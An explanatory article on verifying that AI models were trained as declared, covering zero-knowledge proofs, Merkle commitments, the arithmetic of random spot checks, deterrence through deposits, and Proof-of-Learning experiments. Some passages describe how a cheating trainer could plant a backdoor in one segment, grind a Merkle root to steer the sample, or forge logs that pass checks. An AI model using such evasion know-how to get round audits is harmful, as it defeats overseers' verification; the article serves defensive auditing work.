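# Spot checks and partial proofs of AI training runs

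## What a proof of training has to show, and why people try to prove less

A proof of training is evidence that an AI model came out of the training process its developer describes. The trainer, whom cryptographers call the prover, trains the model and makes claims about the run, such as how long it lasted, which data it used and how much computing it took. The verifier, who may be a regulator, a customer or another government, checks those claims.

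Today, verifiers mostly have to trust what trainers tell them. The European Union's AI Act singles out general-purpose models whose training took more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) points out that regulators get each model's total from its trainer. A firm that pays for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on the firm's own data, sees only the finished model, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that the service may have skipped some of the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that rival governments may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can check that the others do the same.

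In principle, a trainer could use cryptography to prove that every arithmetic operation in a run was done correctly, without revealing the model. For a large run, such a proof would take far more computation than the training. Much of the research is therefore about checking part of a run and drawing conclusions about the whole.

### One training step, and the record of many

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them with its own weights and passes the result to the next layer. Training changes the weights in small steps, often hundreds of thousands or more.

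A step begins with a batch, a small portion of the training data. In the forward pass the program runs the batch through all the layers and gets the model's predictions, which for a language model are probabilities for the next word or piece of a word (a token). Comparing these with the real text gives one number, the loss, which is high when the predictions are bad. In the backward pass the program works from the last layer back to the first and computes, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose a little. The full list of these sensitivities is the gradient. An update rule, the optimizer, then shifts every weight slightly so as to lower the loss. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write the step as a formula, here slightly simplified:

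θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, ∇L(θₜ; xₜ), ηₜ, sₜ)

Here θₜ is the weights before step t, xₜ is the batch, ∇L is the gradient, and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. The optimizer's state, sₜ, is mostly running averages of earlier gradients. The right-hand side determines the left-hand side, apart from rounding, so anyone who has a step's inputs can compute what its output should have been.

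A training transcript is the record of a whole run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, defines it as the run's settings (including the random seed), the training data in the order it was used, and copies of the weights saved during the run, called checkpoints. A checkpoint has to include the optimizer's state for anyone to resume the run from it. The steps between two neighbouring checkpoints make up a segment. Trainers save checkpoints sparingly because they are large. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so saving a copy after every step of a million-step run would take about 810 petabytes.

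### Four claims in one sentence

A developer who announces "we trained this model on this data with this much compute" has made at least four claims:

1. The trainer computed the declared steps correctly.
2. Those steps end in the model under discussion.
3. No data went in except the declared data.
4. The trainer used no more compute than it declared.

Correct computation means that each checkpoint follows from the one before it, given the declared code and data. Most proofs address this claim, but it is weaker than it sounds. Baker and colleagues describe a trainer who submits "training" code that overwrites the weights with values computed elsewhere and hidden in the data files. A verifier who runs that code will reproduce the record perfectly. They therefore ask for both faithfulness, meaning that the declared program gives the declared results, and uniqueness, meaning that nobody could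 in practice have produced the record without doing the run. One of their remedies is to restrict the program so that each step can only add a simple function of the gradients to the old weights. The trainer would then have to disguise the overwriting as gradient descent, which is much harder.

The verifier needs separate evidence linking the transcript to the model, because a trainer could present a flawless transcript of a harmless model and deploy a different one. The verifier has to match the final checkpoint, or an earlier one, with something outside the transcript. In Shavit's design, the chips' built-in software occasionally logs a fingerprint of the weights in memory, and the trainer must produce a transcript that leads to exactly those weights.

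If every step of a training run is shown to be correct and to follow from the one before, no undeclared batch of data can have entered during the run. This doesn't establish what the starting weights or the declared files contain. Starting weights that are not random may already contain the results of earlier training on any data. The declared files may not be what their labels suggest, and might, for instance, hold text that another model wrote. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel from computer security, where a system can guarantee that a program fetched the weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is correct.

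The claim about compute differs from the others because even a complete proof about a transcript covers only the run that the transcript records. A second run in the next building would not appear in it. Baker and colleagues therefore split verification into checking the declared uses of computing and ruling out large undeclared ones. For the second task, they turn to other tools, such as power meters and chip tracking.

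### Re-running a step or proving it

The obvious way to check a training step is to repeat it. The verifier takes the weights, optimizer state, batch and code, computes the step and compares the results. This uses about as much compute as the original step, and it exposes the weights and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, to whoever reruns it. To limit this exposure, Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and secures the machines, while the trainer controls what information leaves the cluster. Chips with built-in isolation could do a similar job, but both sides would have to trust the chip's maker. The verifier also has to accept some tolerance, because two honest runs of the same step often differ in their last digits.

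A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer prove that a computation came out as claimed without revealing anything else about the private inputs. Liang and colleagues list three properties that matter here. Completeness means that an honest trainer can always convince the verifier. Soundness means that a cheating trainer succeeds only with negligible probability. Zero-knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the hidden values beyond the truth of the statement.

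To make such a proof, the trainer rewrites the computation as a huge set of equations over a finite field, for example the whole numbers modulo a large prime. It fills in every intermediate value and then shows that the values satisfy all the equations. The proof system combines the equations into claims about polynomials, so the verifier doesn't have to check them one at a time. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false claim will almost certainly fail at a point drawn at random from a field whose elements are, say, 256 bits long.

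The parties still have to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it, but they need not trust a chip vendor, which helps when they distrust each other's suppliers. Existing systems have two weaknesses. Baker and colleagues note that the proofs they reviewed do not hide the model's architecture, which developers often treat as secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that the provers first convert the model to fixed-point numbers, so the proof covers a computation similar to the one the chips performed, but not identical to it. They find this tolerable for inference (running a finished model) but not for a claim about what the hardware did during training. Their own design aims to fix both problems, but nobody has built it yet.

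### Fixing the record before the check

Any partial check is worthless if the trainer can change the record after learning which part will be checked. A commitment prevents this by fixing the record without revealing it. Commitments are usually made with a cryptographic hash function H, which turns a file of any size into a short string of perhaps 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so a trainer who has published a file's hash cannot later pass off a different file as the original.

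One hash of the whole transcript would do the fixing, but the trainer would then have to hand over the whole transcript to show that any part of it is genuine. A Merkle tree gets round that. Suppose the record has four checkpoints, W₁ to W₄. The trainer hashes each of them:

a = H(W₁), b = H(W₂), c = H(W₃), d = H(W₄)

The trainer then hashes the results in pairs, e = H(a, b) and f = H(c, d), and computes the Merkle root R = H(e, f). It publishes only R. Later, the verifier asks for W₃, and the trainer sends W₃ together with d and e. The verifier computes c from W₃, then f from c and d, then H(e, f), and checks that the result equals R. If the trainer had altered a single weight in W₃, c would have been different, and so would f and the root.

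The other three checkpoints stay private. If the contents are easy to guess, as with a batch of public text, the trainer should mix a secret random number into each leaf before hashing, so that an outsider can't test guesses against the hash. Checking one leaf takes two accompanying hashes in a tree of four leaves, and only twenty in a tree of a million.

Committing to a computation takes far less time than proving it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate values of one inference, against 388 seconds to prove that inference with zkLLM, a system from 2024. But a commitment only stops the record from being changed unnoticed. The record could have been false from the start, so somebody still has to check it.

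### The price of proving everything

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat a factor of about 500,000 as the prevailing estimate of the overhead a full proof would add to training. The number comes from a footnote in Baker and colleagues, who call it a back-of-the-envelope estimate. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. The model ordinarily handles 668 tokens a second on the same type of chip, an Nvidia A100. Baker and colleagues counted one token per proof and multiplied the two numbers to get roughly 500,000.

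So the estimate describes inference, which has no backward pass and no update. It also seems far too high. According to Xia and colleagues, the 803 seconds cover a pass over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token, and the same multiplication then gives an overhead factor of about 260. That is probably too low, because a model uses the chip less efficiently when it writes text token by token than when it reads a long text in a single pass. Without a proof, a pass over 2,048 tokens takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, or about a third of a second on an A100 at half its peak speed. Compared with that, zkLLM takes two or three thousand times as long.

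The 2026 figures for training are similar. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model, takes 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. All the provers in their survey that handle whole update steps of large language models are limited to this kind of fine-tuning, so applying the factor of 1,000 to pre-training, where every weight changes, is an extrapolation. Liang and colleagues cite about 15 minutes per step for Kaizen, a prover of full training, on a small image-recognition network.

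Xia and colleagues give several reasons why a proof takes so much computing. AI chips are fast at 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but a proof works with field elements of 31 to 256 bits, and multiplying two 256-bit elements takes many ordinary multiplications. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one low-rank step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip only because it processes the layers one at a time. It also has to commit to much of this data and move it in and out of memory.

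Even the lower factor, 1,000, makes a full proof of a frontier run unaffordable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume a training budget of $100 million for a model with 405 billion parameters. At the same price for computing, the proof would cost $100 billion. Using more machines would produce the proof sooner but would not lower its cost.

This may change. The fastest entry in Xia and colleagues' survey, a figure from the company Attestable, is 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one chip, but it covers only inference. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of tools for governing models in use, still describes proofs of inference at frontier scale as a research problem because of their overhead.

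There are three ways to prove less, which can be pictured on a grid where each column is a training step, in order from left to right, and each row is a layer of the model. A million steps and a hundred layers make 100 million cells, and a full proof covers them all. Sampling steps means picking a few whole columns at random. Selecting layers means picking rows, or stretches of rows, which is feasible because a prover can treat layers separately, as *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) does for inference. Proving only the last stage, usually the fine-tuning, covers a block at the right-hand edge and nothing before it. Proving less saves a lot of compute. If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much compute as running it, proving a hundred sampled steps out of a million takes as much as 100,000 ordinary steps, or a tenth of the run. Re-running a step takes even less than proving it. *OVIG* (2026) re-runs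 sampled stretches of training, and the total came to between 1.04 and 1.48 times the resources of unverified training, depending on how much the verifiers sampled. All three methods leave some cells unchecked, and a trainer can cheat there without failing the check. Only random sampling after the commitment keeps the trainer from knowing in advance which cells those will be.

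## How the chance of catching a cheat depends on the number of checks

Suppose a trainer has committed to a transcript of K segments, and the verifier picks q of them at random and re-runs each one. A segment is bad if its recorded end does not follow from its recorded start under the declared code and data, and good otherwise. If m segments are bad, the cheated fraction is s = m/K. Assume for the moment that bad segments always fail the re-run and good ones always pass. The trainer then escapes detection only if none of the q segments is bad.

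### Counting the draws that miss

There are C(K, q) ways to choose q segments out of K (read "K choose q"), and C(K − m, q) of them contain no bad segment. All choices are equally likely, so

P(miss) = C(K − m, q) / C(K, q)

With 10 segments, 2 of them bad, and 3 draws, this is 56/120, or 47%. Taken one draw at a time, the same probability is a product:

P(miss) = (K − m)/K × (K − m − 1)/(K − 1) × … × (K − m − q + 1)/(K − q + 1)

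The first factor is 1 − s. Each later factor is a little smaller, because every honest segment that leaves the pool raises the share of bad ones among the rest. Putting the first factor in place of all the others therefore gives an upper bound:

P(miss) ≤ (1 − s)^q

In the small example, the bound is 51%. With 1,000 segments, 100 of them bad, and 29 draws, the bound is 4.7% and the exact figure is 4.5%, so the bound is usually good enough. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bound for a system in which one scientist spot-checks another's training run.

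Let β be the miss probability that the verifier is willing to accept. Setting (1 − s)^q ≤ β and taking logarithms gives

q ≥ ln β / ln(1 − s)

For small s, ln(1 − s) is close to −s, so at β = 5% the verifier needs about 3/s draws.

| Cheated fraction s | Draws for 95% detection | Draws for 99% | Draws for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

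Raising the chance of catching a cheat from 95% to 99.9% takes a little more than twice as many checks. Catching a cheat one-tenth the size with the same probability takes ten times as many.

The bound does not depend on the length of the run. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, applied the same arithmetic to files that a client stores on someone else's server. If the server has corrupted 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks, checking 460 random blocks detects the corruption with more than 99% probability. The same number is enough for a file of ten million blocks with 1% corrupted. In training, 299 draws are 30% of a run with 1,000 segments but 0.03% of a run with a million. The exact formula does depend on the number of segments, K, and the verifier needs noticeably fewer draws than the bound suggests when the sample is a large part of the run.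 With 10 bad segments among 10,000, about 2,590 draws are enough for 95% detection, instead of 2,995.

But assuming a constant s is optimistic for long runs. If the trainer needs to tamper with only a fixed number of segments, s shrinks as the run gets longer. When only one segment is bad (m = 1), the exact formula reduces to a detection probability of q/K. Checking 299 of 10,000 segments then finds the bad one about 3% of the time, and the verifier has to check 95% of the run to find it 95% of the time.

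No rule for choosing the segments can guarantee more than a q/K chance of checking a single tampered segment. The K segments' chances of selection add up to q, so at least one segment has a chance of q/K or less, and a trainer who knows the rule can tamper with that one. Drawing uniformly gives every segment a chance of q/K, which is the best possible worst case. A verifier might still favour the last segments on the theory that later training removes the effects of earlier tampering, but that is an empirical assumption.

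The chance of catching a cheat also depends on the length of the segments. Say a run has a million steps, the verifier can re-run 30,000 of them, and the trainer has skipped one continuous stretch of 10,000. With segments of 100 steps, the verifier gets 300 draws and misses the gap about 5% of the time. With segments of 1,000 steps, the verifier gets only 30 draws and misses it 74% of the time. Shorter segments do not help against a single altered step, since the chance of re-running it is 3% either way. The 100-step segments also require the trainer to save ten times as many checkpoints.

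### Checks that make mistakes

Because the verifier has to tolerate small numerical differences, some bad segments may pass. If a bad segment fails its check with probability b, each draw exposes the trainer with probability sb, and the chance of missing the cheat after q draws is about (1 − sb)^q. At s = 10%, 95% detection takes 29 draws if every bad segment fails its check, 59 if half do, and 299 if a tenth do.

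This treats b as a probability that is the same for every bad segment. If a trainer finds a kind of tampering that always stays within the tolerance, b = 0 and no number of draws will catch it. A loose tolerance can also let through less deliberate cases. In one of SciCheck's test runs, a segment the trainer had only partly computed passed its check for this reason.

The formula stays the same if the verifier checks proofs of the segments instead of re-running them. A proof of a whole step brings b very close to 1, but the verifier still has to sample a bad step to catch the cheat. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, whose proofs also sample inside each step, add up the probabilities of the different ways a cheat could escape detection. If 1% of all steps are bad and the verifier samples 1,000, the largest term is the chance that the sample contains no bad step, which is 0.99^1000, or about 4.3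 × 10⁻⁵. Failures of the cryptography are far less likely, so strengthening it would barely reduce the total.

Honest segments can also fail. If each fails independently with probability f, the verifier rejects an honest run with probability 1 − (1 − f)^q. At f = 0.5%, it rejects 13.5% of honest runs with 29 draws, 78% with 299, and nearly all of them with 2,995. To reject no more than 1% of honest runs at 299 draws, f can be at most about 1 in 30,000.

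It therefore matters whether a published false rejection rate refers to a segment or to a whole audit. *OVIG*'s analysis of payments assumes a rate of 0.5% for the whole audit, while the highest rate in its main test of honest runs, 0.433%, is for a single step. An audit of two steps at that rate would exceed 0.5%. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the test used a stricter limit than the one *OVIG* deploys. The paper also gives a formula that does not assume that segments fail independently. If R segments of an honest run would fail, the verifier rejects the run whenever the sample includes at least one of them, which happens with probability 1 − C(K − R, q)/C(K, q).

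A verifier can reduce false alarms by tolerating a few failures, but it must then draw more segments. With s = 10%, b = 1 and f = 0.5% again, suppose the verifier draws 60 segments and rejects the run only if three or more fail. It then rejects about 0.35% of honest runs and misses about 4% of cheating ones. However, a trainer who has tampered with only one or two segments now passes even if the verifier draws them. The verifier can avoid this by investigating each failure, for example by repeating the re-run on other machines, but that takes more work.

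### What makes a draw valid

All these numbers assume that the draw is random from the trainer's point of view, and that the segments available for checking are the ones that produced the model. If either assumption fails, the true detection probability can fall to zero while the formula still gives 95%.

The commitment has to come before the draw, since otherwise the trainer could compute only the 29 drawn segments properly and invent the rest.

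The trainer also must not be able to predict or steer the draw. The Merkle root of the transcript is not a safe source for the draw on its own, although it looks random and requires no outside input. The trainer can compute the root privately, see which segments it selects, and, if a bad one is among them, change a random number in some small leaf and try again. This takes about 21 attempts on average when the miss probability is 4.7%, and about 23,000 when it is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, but each attempt takes only a few hashes. *OVIG* prevents this by mixing the commitments with a public random value that does not exist until the trainer has posted them, such as the hash of a later block on a blockchain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the verifier choose a secret seed before training, publish a commitment to it, and reveal the seed after signing off the finished record. The commitment stops the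 verifier from switching seeds after seeing the record, for example to target a particular segment.

The draws have to stay hidden until the whole run is fixed, but the trainer would like to learn earlier which checkpoints it may delete to free up storage. SciCheck's protocol therefore has the trainer commit to one epoch (one pass through the training data) at a time, after which the verifier reveals that epoch's draws. Nguyen and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in this. The total number of draws is fixed, so once the last one has appeared, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. With 10 draws placed uniformly at random, about an eleventh of the run comes after the last draw on average, and those steps lead directly to the finished model.

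They suggest fixing this by deciding separately for each segment, with probability q/K, whether to check it, so that earlier draws don't help predict later ones. The probability of missing every bad segment becomes (1 − q/K)^m. For 1,000 segments, 100 bad ones and an average of 29 checks, this is 5.3%, slightly higher than with a fixed number of checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe another arrangement, which divides the run into windows, each with its own seed. The verifier reveals a window's seed after the trainer has frozen that window and before the trainer deletes its data.

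If the trainer cannot produce a sampled segment, the verifier has to count it as a failure. If the verifier accepted that a disk had crashed and drew a replacement, a cheating trainer could claim a crash whenever a bad segment was drawn. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply the same rule to late answers and to trainers who break off the audit after learning which segments were drawn.

Finally, the segments have to join into one chain that ends in the delivered model. Otherwise the trainer could deliver a different model, and even a verifier who checked all K segments would find nothing wrong. SciCheck's protocol, as its paper describes it, does not yet rule this out. In *OVIG*, K segments share K + 1 committed states, so each segment ends in the state where the next one starts. The first state has to match the declared starting model, and the last has to match the delivered model. If the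 trainer froze part of the model during fine-tuning, the verifier also checks that this part has not changed.

These comparisons take only a few hashes, and without them a sample would provide no evidence about the final model. If the chain starts and ends in the right places and every link is correct, the delivered model is the product of the declared run. So if the model is anything else, at least one link must be bad, though there may be only one.

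### Saving work and changing the model

How much protection random checks give depends on the trainer's goal. A trainer who wants to save money has to skip a lot of work, because skipping 1% of the steps saves only about 1% of the cost, and skipping more raises the chance of getting caught. A trainer who skips 30% of the segments has a 97% chance of being caught in 10 draws.

Spot checks on outsourced computing were first used for projects that pay strangers on the internet for computing time. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Mironov, 2001) dealt with these projects, where participants have a reason to claim credit for work they did not do. By 2004, researchers had workers commit to all their results in a Merkle tree before the supervisor drew a sample, the same two steps that today's training checks use.

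Large false declarations are also easy to catch with random checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a trainer that uses ten times as much data as it declared. Nine-tenths of the batches then contain data missing from the committed dataset, so two random checks expose the trainer with 99% probability. This holds only if the steps that used the extra data appear in the record.

Altering a model is different, because a small change to the record can be as useful to the trainer as a large one. The trainer may want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, or to swap in another model's weights halfway through and continue honestly from there. Either may need only one bad segment, in which case the detection probability is q/K. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a single well-chosen bad step in a run of T steps has roughly a k/T chance of being among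 k sampled steps, or one in a thousand for 1,000 samples from a million steps.

The trainer could also spread the change over many segments, so that each deviates only slightly. This raises s but lowers b, and the trainer gains if b falls faster than s rises. The outcome depends on how much deviation the tolerance allows, which the counting formula does not determine.

File storage has the same two kinds of cheat. A server that wants to resell disk space must delete a lot, and a sample will show it. A server that has lost a single block and wants to hide it will usually pass. Ateniese and colleagues deal with the second case by using an error-correcting code to add redundant blocks before the file is uploaded, and by hiding from the server which blocks belong together. The owner can then repair small losses, and a loss too large to repair affects so many blocks that a sample is likely to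 find it. They report that, for reasonable settings, the encoding cuts the chance of undetected damage from about 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰.

Applying the same code to a training transcript would not have this effect. In the storage case, the owner encodes a file known to be correct, but a cheating trainer would encode a transcript that is already false, and the code would preserve the false version.

### Why a raw transcript does not spread its errors

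Theoretical computer science has an encoding that makes a false computation look wrong almost everywhere. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) showed in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* that the record of any computation, even a long one, can be rewritten so that a checker needs very little time to check it. Walfish and Blumberg write in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* that the aim of this work was to let one reliable PC supervise many supercomputers. Such records later became known as probabilistically checkable proofs, or PCPs. Harsha (2004), in *Robust PCPs of Proximity and Shorter PCPs*, describes them as a format for rewriting proofs so that the checker has to probe only a few bits.

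A toy example shows why the rewriting is essential. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, and we list the difference between each segment's recorded end and its correct end. If the run is honest, every entry is zero. If one segment is bad, one entry isn't zero, and checking a single entry at random finds it with probability 1/1,000.

Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 999 passes through all 1,000 numbers, and its values at 100,000 points form a new, longer list. If the run was honest, the polynomial is zero everywhere. If even one of the original numbers is not zero, the polynomial can be zero at no more than 999 points. So even one error makes at least 99% of the new list nonzero, and checking a single value at random finds it with at least 99% probability.

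The example skips the hard part, which is proving that the encoded list comes from the training arithmetic. To do this, the trainer must encode all the intermediate values, including those of honest segments, which brings back much of the work of a full proof. Babai and colleagues also require the statement being tested to be in an error-correcting code, because their checker would otherwise miss slight changes to it.

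Committing to a transcript with a Merkle tree fixes its values but does not spread an error in one segment to the others. Suppose the trainer overwrites the weights in segment 400 of 1,000 and then trains correctly from the new weights. The final model is wrong, but 999 of the 1,000 local checks pass because every segment except 400 was computed correctly from the weights it started with.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues present their design as an extension of the PCP idea to training, in which random checks of snapshots replace a check of the whole run. This comparison makes sampling look stronger than it is. They use a modern proof system within each sampled step, but they choose the steps from an ordinary record, and they state in their security analysis that sampling cannot reliably find a single bad step. The upgrade they mention would remove this gap by proving every step and folding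 the proofs together during the run, but it would also bring back the work that sampling was meant to avoid.

### When a moderate risk is enough to deter

A 50% chance of detecting cheating may be enough for an audit, though it would be far too low for an encryption scheme. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) defines a covert adversary as one who is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught, which Aumann and Lindell think is a fair description of many companies and governments. A protocol has deterrence factor ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. This probability applies only to runs in which the adversary cheats. If ε is 0.5 and an adversary cheats in one run out of a hundred, the chance of catching it in that run is at least 50%.

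Their basic protocol is a small spot check. One party prepares two scrambled copies of a program, the other opens one at random to inspect it, and they then use the unopened copy. The inspection finds a bad copy half the time, so ε = 1/2. If the first party prepares ten copies and the other opens nine, ε = 9/10.

For a spot check of training, the deterrence factor ε is lower than the 95% in the table. The definition covers any attempt to cheat, including one that needs only a single bad segment, so ε for q draws from K segments is q/K. A verifier can claim 95% only against trainers who have to cheat in many segments.

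Checks across many runs help catch a trainer who cheats habitually. If a trainer tampers with one segment in every run and has a 3% chance of being caught each time, the chance of being caught at least once is about 50% after 23 runs and 95% after 99. This is useful for a cloud provider with many customers, but it does not help if the trainer wants to cheat only once.

The other way to make a small risk count is to raise the penalty. Golle and Stubblebine, in *Distributed Computing with Payout*, had already joined the checking of outsourced work to a payment scheme, on the assumption that participants want money. *OVIG* works out the condition for training. The customer pays a reward R if the audit passes. If it fails, the trainer gets no reward and loses a penalty L from a deposit that it paid in beforehand. Honest training costs C, and cheating saves an amount S. A successful cheat is worth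 an extra V to the trainer, such as the value of a working backdoor. The audit detects the cheat with probability p and rejects an honest run with probability η. The expected payoffs are then:

Honest: (1 − η)R − C − ηL

Cheating: (1 − p)(R + V) − (C − S) − pL

Honesty pays better when

(p − η)(R + L) > S + (1 − p)V

and solving for the penalty gives

L > (S + (1 − p)V) / (p − η) − R

Take a fine-tuning job that pays $100,000 and costs $80,000 to do honestly, with 1,000 segments, 29 draws and η = 0.5%. A trainer who skips 10% of the work saves $8,000 and has no other motive. Here p is about 95%, and the fraction on the right comes to about $8,400. This is far below the reward, so the risk of not getting paid is deterrent enough. (*OVIG* still asks for a penalty that covers the auditors' fee.)

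Now let the trainer plant a backdoor worth $1 million to it in a single segment, with no saving in work. The detection probability drops to 2.9%, and the penalty has to exceed

(0.971 × $1,000,000) / (0.029 − 0.005) − $100,000 ≈ $40.4 million

Few trainers could put down 400 times the price of a job. Honest trainers would not want to either, because a 0.5% chance of losing $40.4 million by mistake means an average loss of about $200,000. The customer would have to raise the reward to more than $280,000 to make the job worth taking. Checking more segments is the better remedy. With 299 draws and η still at 0.5%, a penalty of about $2.3 million is enough, and an honest trainer can expect a small profit at the original price.

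*OVIG* notes that a suitable reward and deposit exist whenever p is greater than η. This condition is easy to meet for large-scale cheating but may not be for a single bad segment. If honest segments fail independently at a rate of 0.5%, an audit with 29 draws rejects 13.5% of honest runs, and the backdoor raises the chance of rejection by at most 2.9 percentage points. The p in the formula should then be the chance that the audit rejects the cheating run for any reason. That chance is only just above η, so the necessary penalty becomes very large. A trainer who is caught can also plausibly blame the hardware.

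Deterrence fails when the gain from cheating exceeds any penalty the verifier can impose. With 29 draws from 1,000 segments and η = 0.5%, the condition protects only against single-segment cheats worth less than about 2.5% of the reward and penalty combined. Penalties are limited because a company can lose no more than it owns and a government may refuse to pay. Aumann and Lindell warn against assuming that people will do anything to avoid getting caught, because they weigh the risk against the benefit. A state that expects a lasting military advantage from one altered model may accept a 95% risk of exposure, especially if it would be exposed only after it has the model.

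## Experiments that re-run sampled training segments

The sampling formulas assume that re-running an honest segment of training gives the same result, while re-running a bad segment gives a different one. Researchers have been testing both assumptions since 2021, mostly on small image models.

### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed re-running parts of a logged training run so that the owner of a stolen model could show that they had trained it. A company that outsourced training to strangers' computers could use the same method to check the work.

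The trainer saves the weights every k training steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It then encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it. Finally, it signs the log and publishes it with a time stamp, so that a thief can't later present a copy as the original.

The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have started from random weights, the verifier runs a standard statistical test on each layer to see whether its weights fit the distribution they supposedly came from. The test is sensitive enough that a small image classifier failed it after an average of seven training steps, when its accuracy was still barely above chance. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own log.

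Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and picks the few largest moves in every epoch. For each of these, it loads the recorded starting checkpoint, trains for k steps on the recorded batches, and measures the distance between the result and the recorded ending checkpoint. The log passes if all these final distances are within a tolerance.

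Jia and colleagues chose to re-run the largest steps to catch a particular kind of forgery. A thief who has a finished model but no training log could splice a short run from random weights onto a little fine-tuning of the stolen model. Every step in this log would be genuine except the jump from one piece to the other. In their tests, the jump was about as long as the distance between two unrelated models and far longer than any genuine step, so re-running the largest step of each epoch was enough to expose it. In a run of 200 epochs and 78,000 steps, that meant re-running 200 steps. A verifier who chose 200 steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump.

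They also measured how closely honest training can be reproduced, using two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They expressed differences in weights as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. On CIFAR-10, re-running a single step gave weights that differed from the recorded ones by about 0.001 of this distance. Repeating the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, gave a difference of 0.96, almost as large as between independently trained models, because small hardware differences had grown over 78,000 steps. Switching the software to deterministic operations reduced the difference only to 0.57, slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

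With one checkpoint per epoch (every 390 steps), the error stayed well below 1. A verifier can therefore check short segments even where comparing whole runs would be useless. Many trainers already save a checkpoint after every epoch, so in this setting the log took no extra storage for weights.

Jia and colleagues believed that forging a log would take at least as much work as training, although part of their argument was a conjecture. Within two years, other researchers and then Jia and colleagues had forged logs that passed the check, using less work than training would take.

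### Attempts at repair

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, put the failure down to two features of the check. It followed a fixed rule for what counts as suspicious, which a cheat can plan around, and it accepted small discrepancies. (Jia and colleagues had themselves suggested adding some random checks.)

In Zhao and colleagues' protocol, the trainer publishes a hash of every checkpoint before the verifiers draw segments at random. The protocol prescribes a random seed for each segment, which fixes the batches, and a re-run has to reproduce the recorded weights exactly. For machines that round differently, Zhao and colleagues would allow a tolerance too small to help a trainer cheat.

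The experiments used small image models trained for 1,000 epochs, with one epoch per segment. Checking 50 segments took each verifier 6.1% of the training time. Five verifiers check the same segments in every run, so together they use about 30%. Logs in which every segment was bad never passed, but this is a weak test because a single check exposes them. Trainers who did only part of the work honestly sometimes passed. When each verifier checked at least ten segments, and the reward was twice the training cost with no fine, a trainer lost money on average unless it did at least 90% of the segments properly.

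Zhao and colleagues also had to stop verifiers from skipping the checks. If nearly all trainers are honest, a verifier who reports "no problem" without looking will almost always be right. The trainer therefore runs a secretly chosen fifth of the segments with a different prescribed seed, and the verifiers are paid for finding these segments.

All this makes cheating unprofitable for a trainer who wants to save work. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer may also profit from the corrupted model itself, and they leave that case to future research. Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025), who build a blockchain around similar random checks in *SEDULity*, also point out that the check is a live exchange between the trainer and the verifiers, so anyone who comes later has to trust the verifiers about the result.

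Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *PoLO* that exact hash comparison may also reject honest trainers whose results differ only in the last digits. Their own system does not re-run training. The trainer divides the run into stretches and, in each one, embeds a watermark in the weights, a hidden pattern computed from a hash of the previous stretch. The verifier only has to read the watermarks, which takes 1.5% to 10% of the computing that earlier checks needed. In the paper's tests, forging the chain of watermarks took 1.1 to 4 times as much computing as producing it honestly.

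The margin is thin at the lower end, and it matters only to a forger who is trying to save money. The verifier also never sees the data or recomputes an update, so the watermarks are evidence that somebody put in the effort, but not that the declared data went into the model.

Chang, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (USENIX Security, 2025) that the weakness of re-running schemes "has not been fixed yet". They propose a different test for cases where several parties claim the same model. Each party hands over its checkpoints and training program, but no data. For each party, the verifier constructs a small set of artificial images that would push the weights along the path recorded in the checkpoints. It then trains new models on these images and tests them on real ones. The party whose images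 produce the most accurate models wins. The idea is that an honest path carries more detailed information about real data than a forged one.

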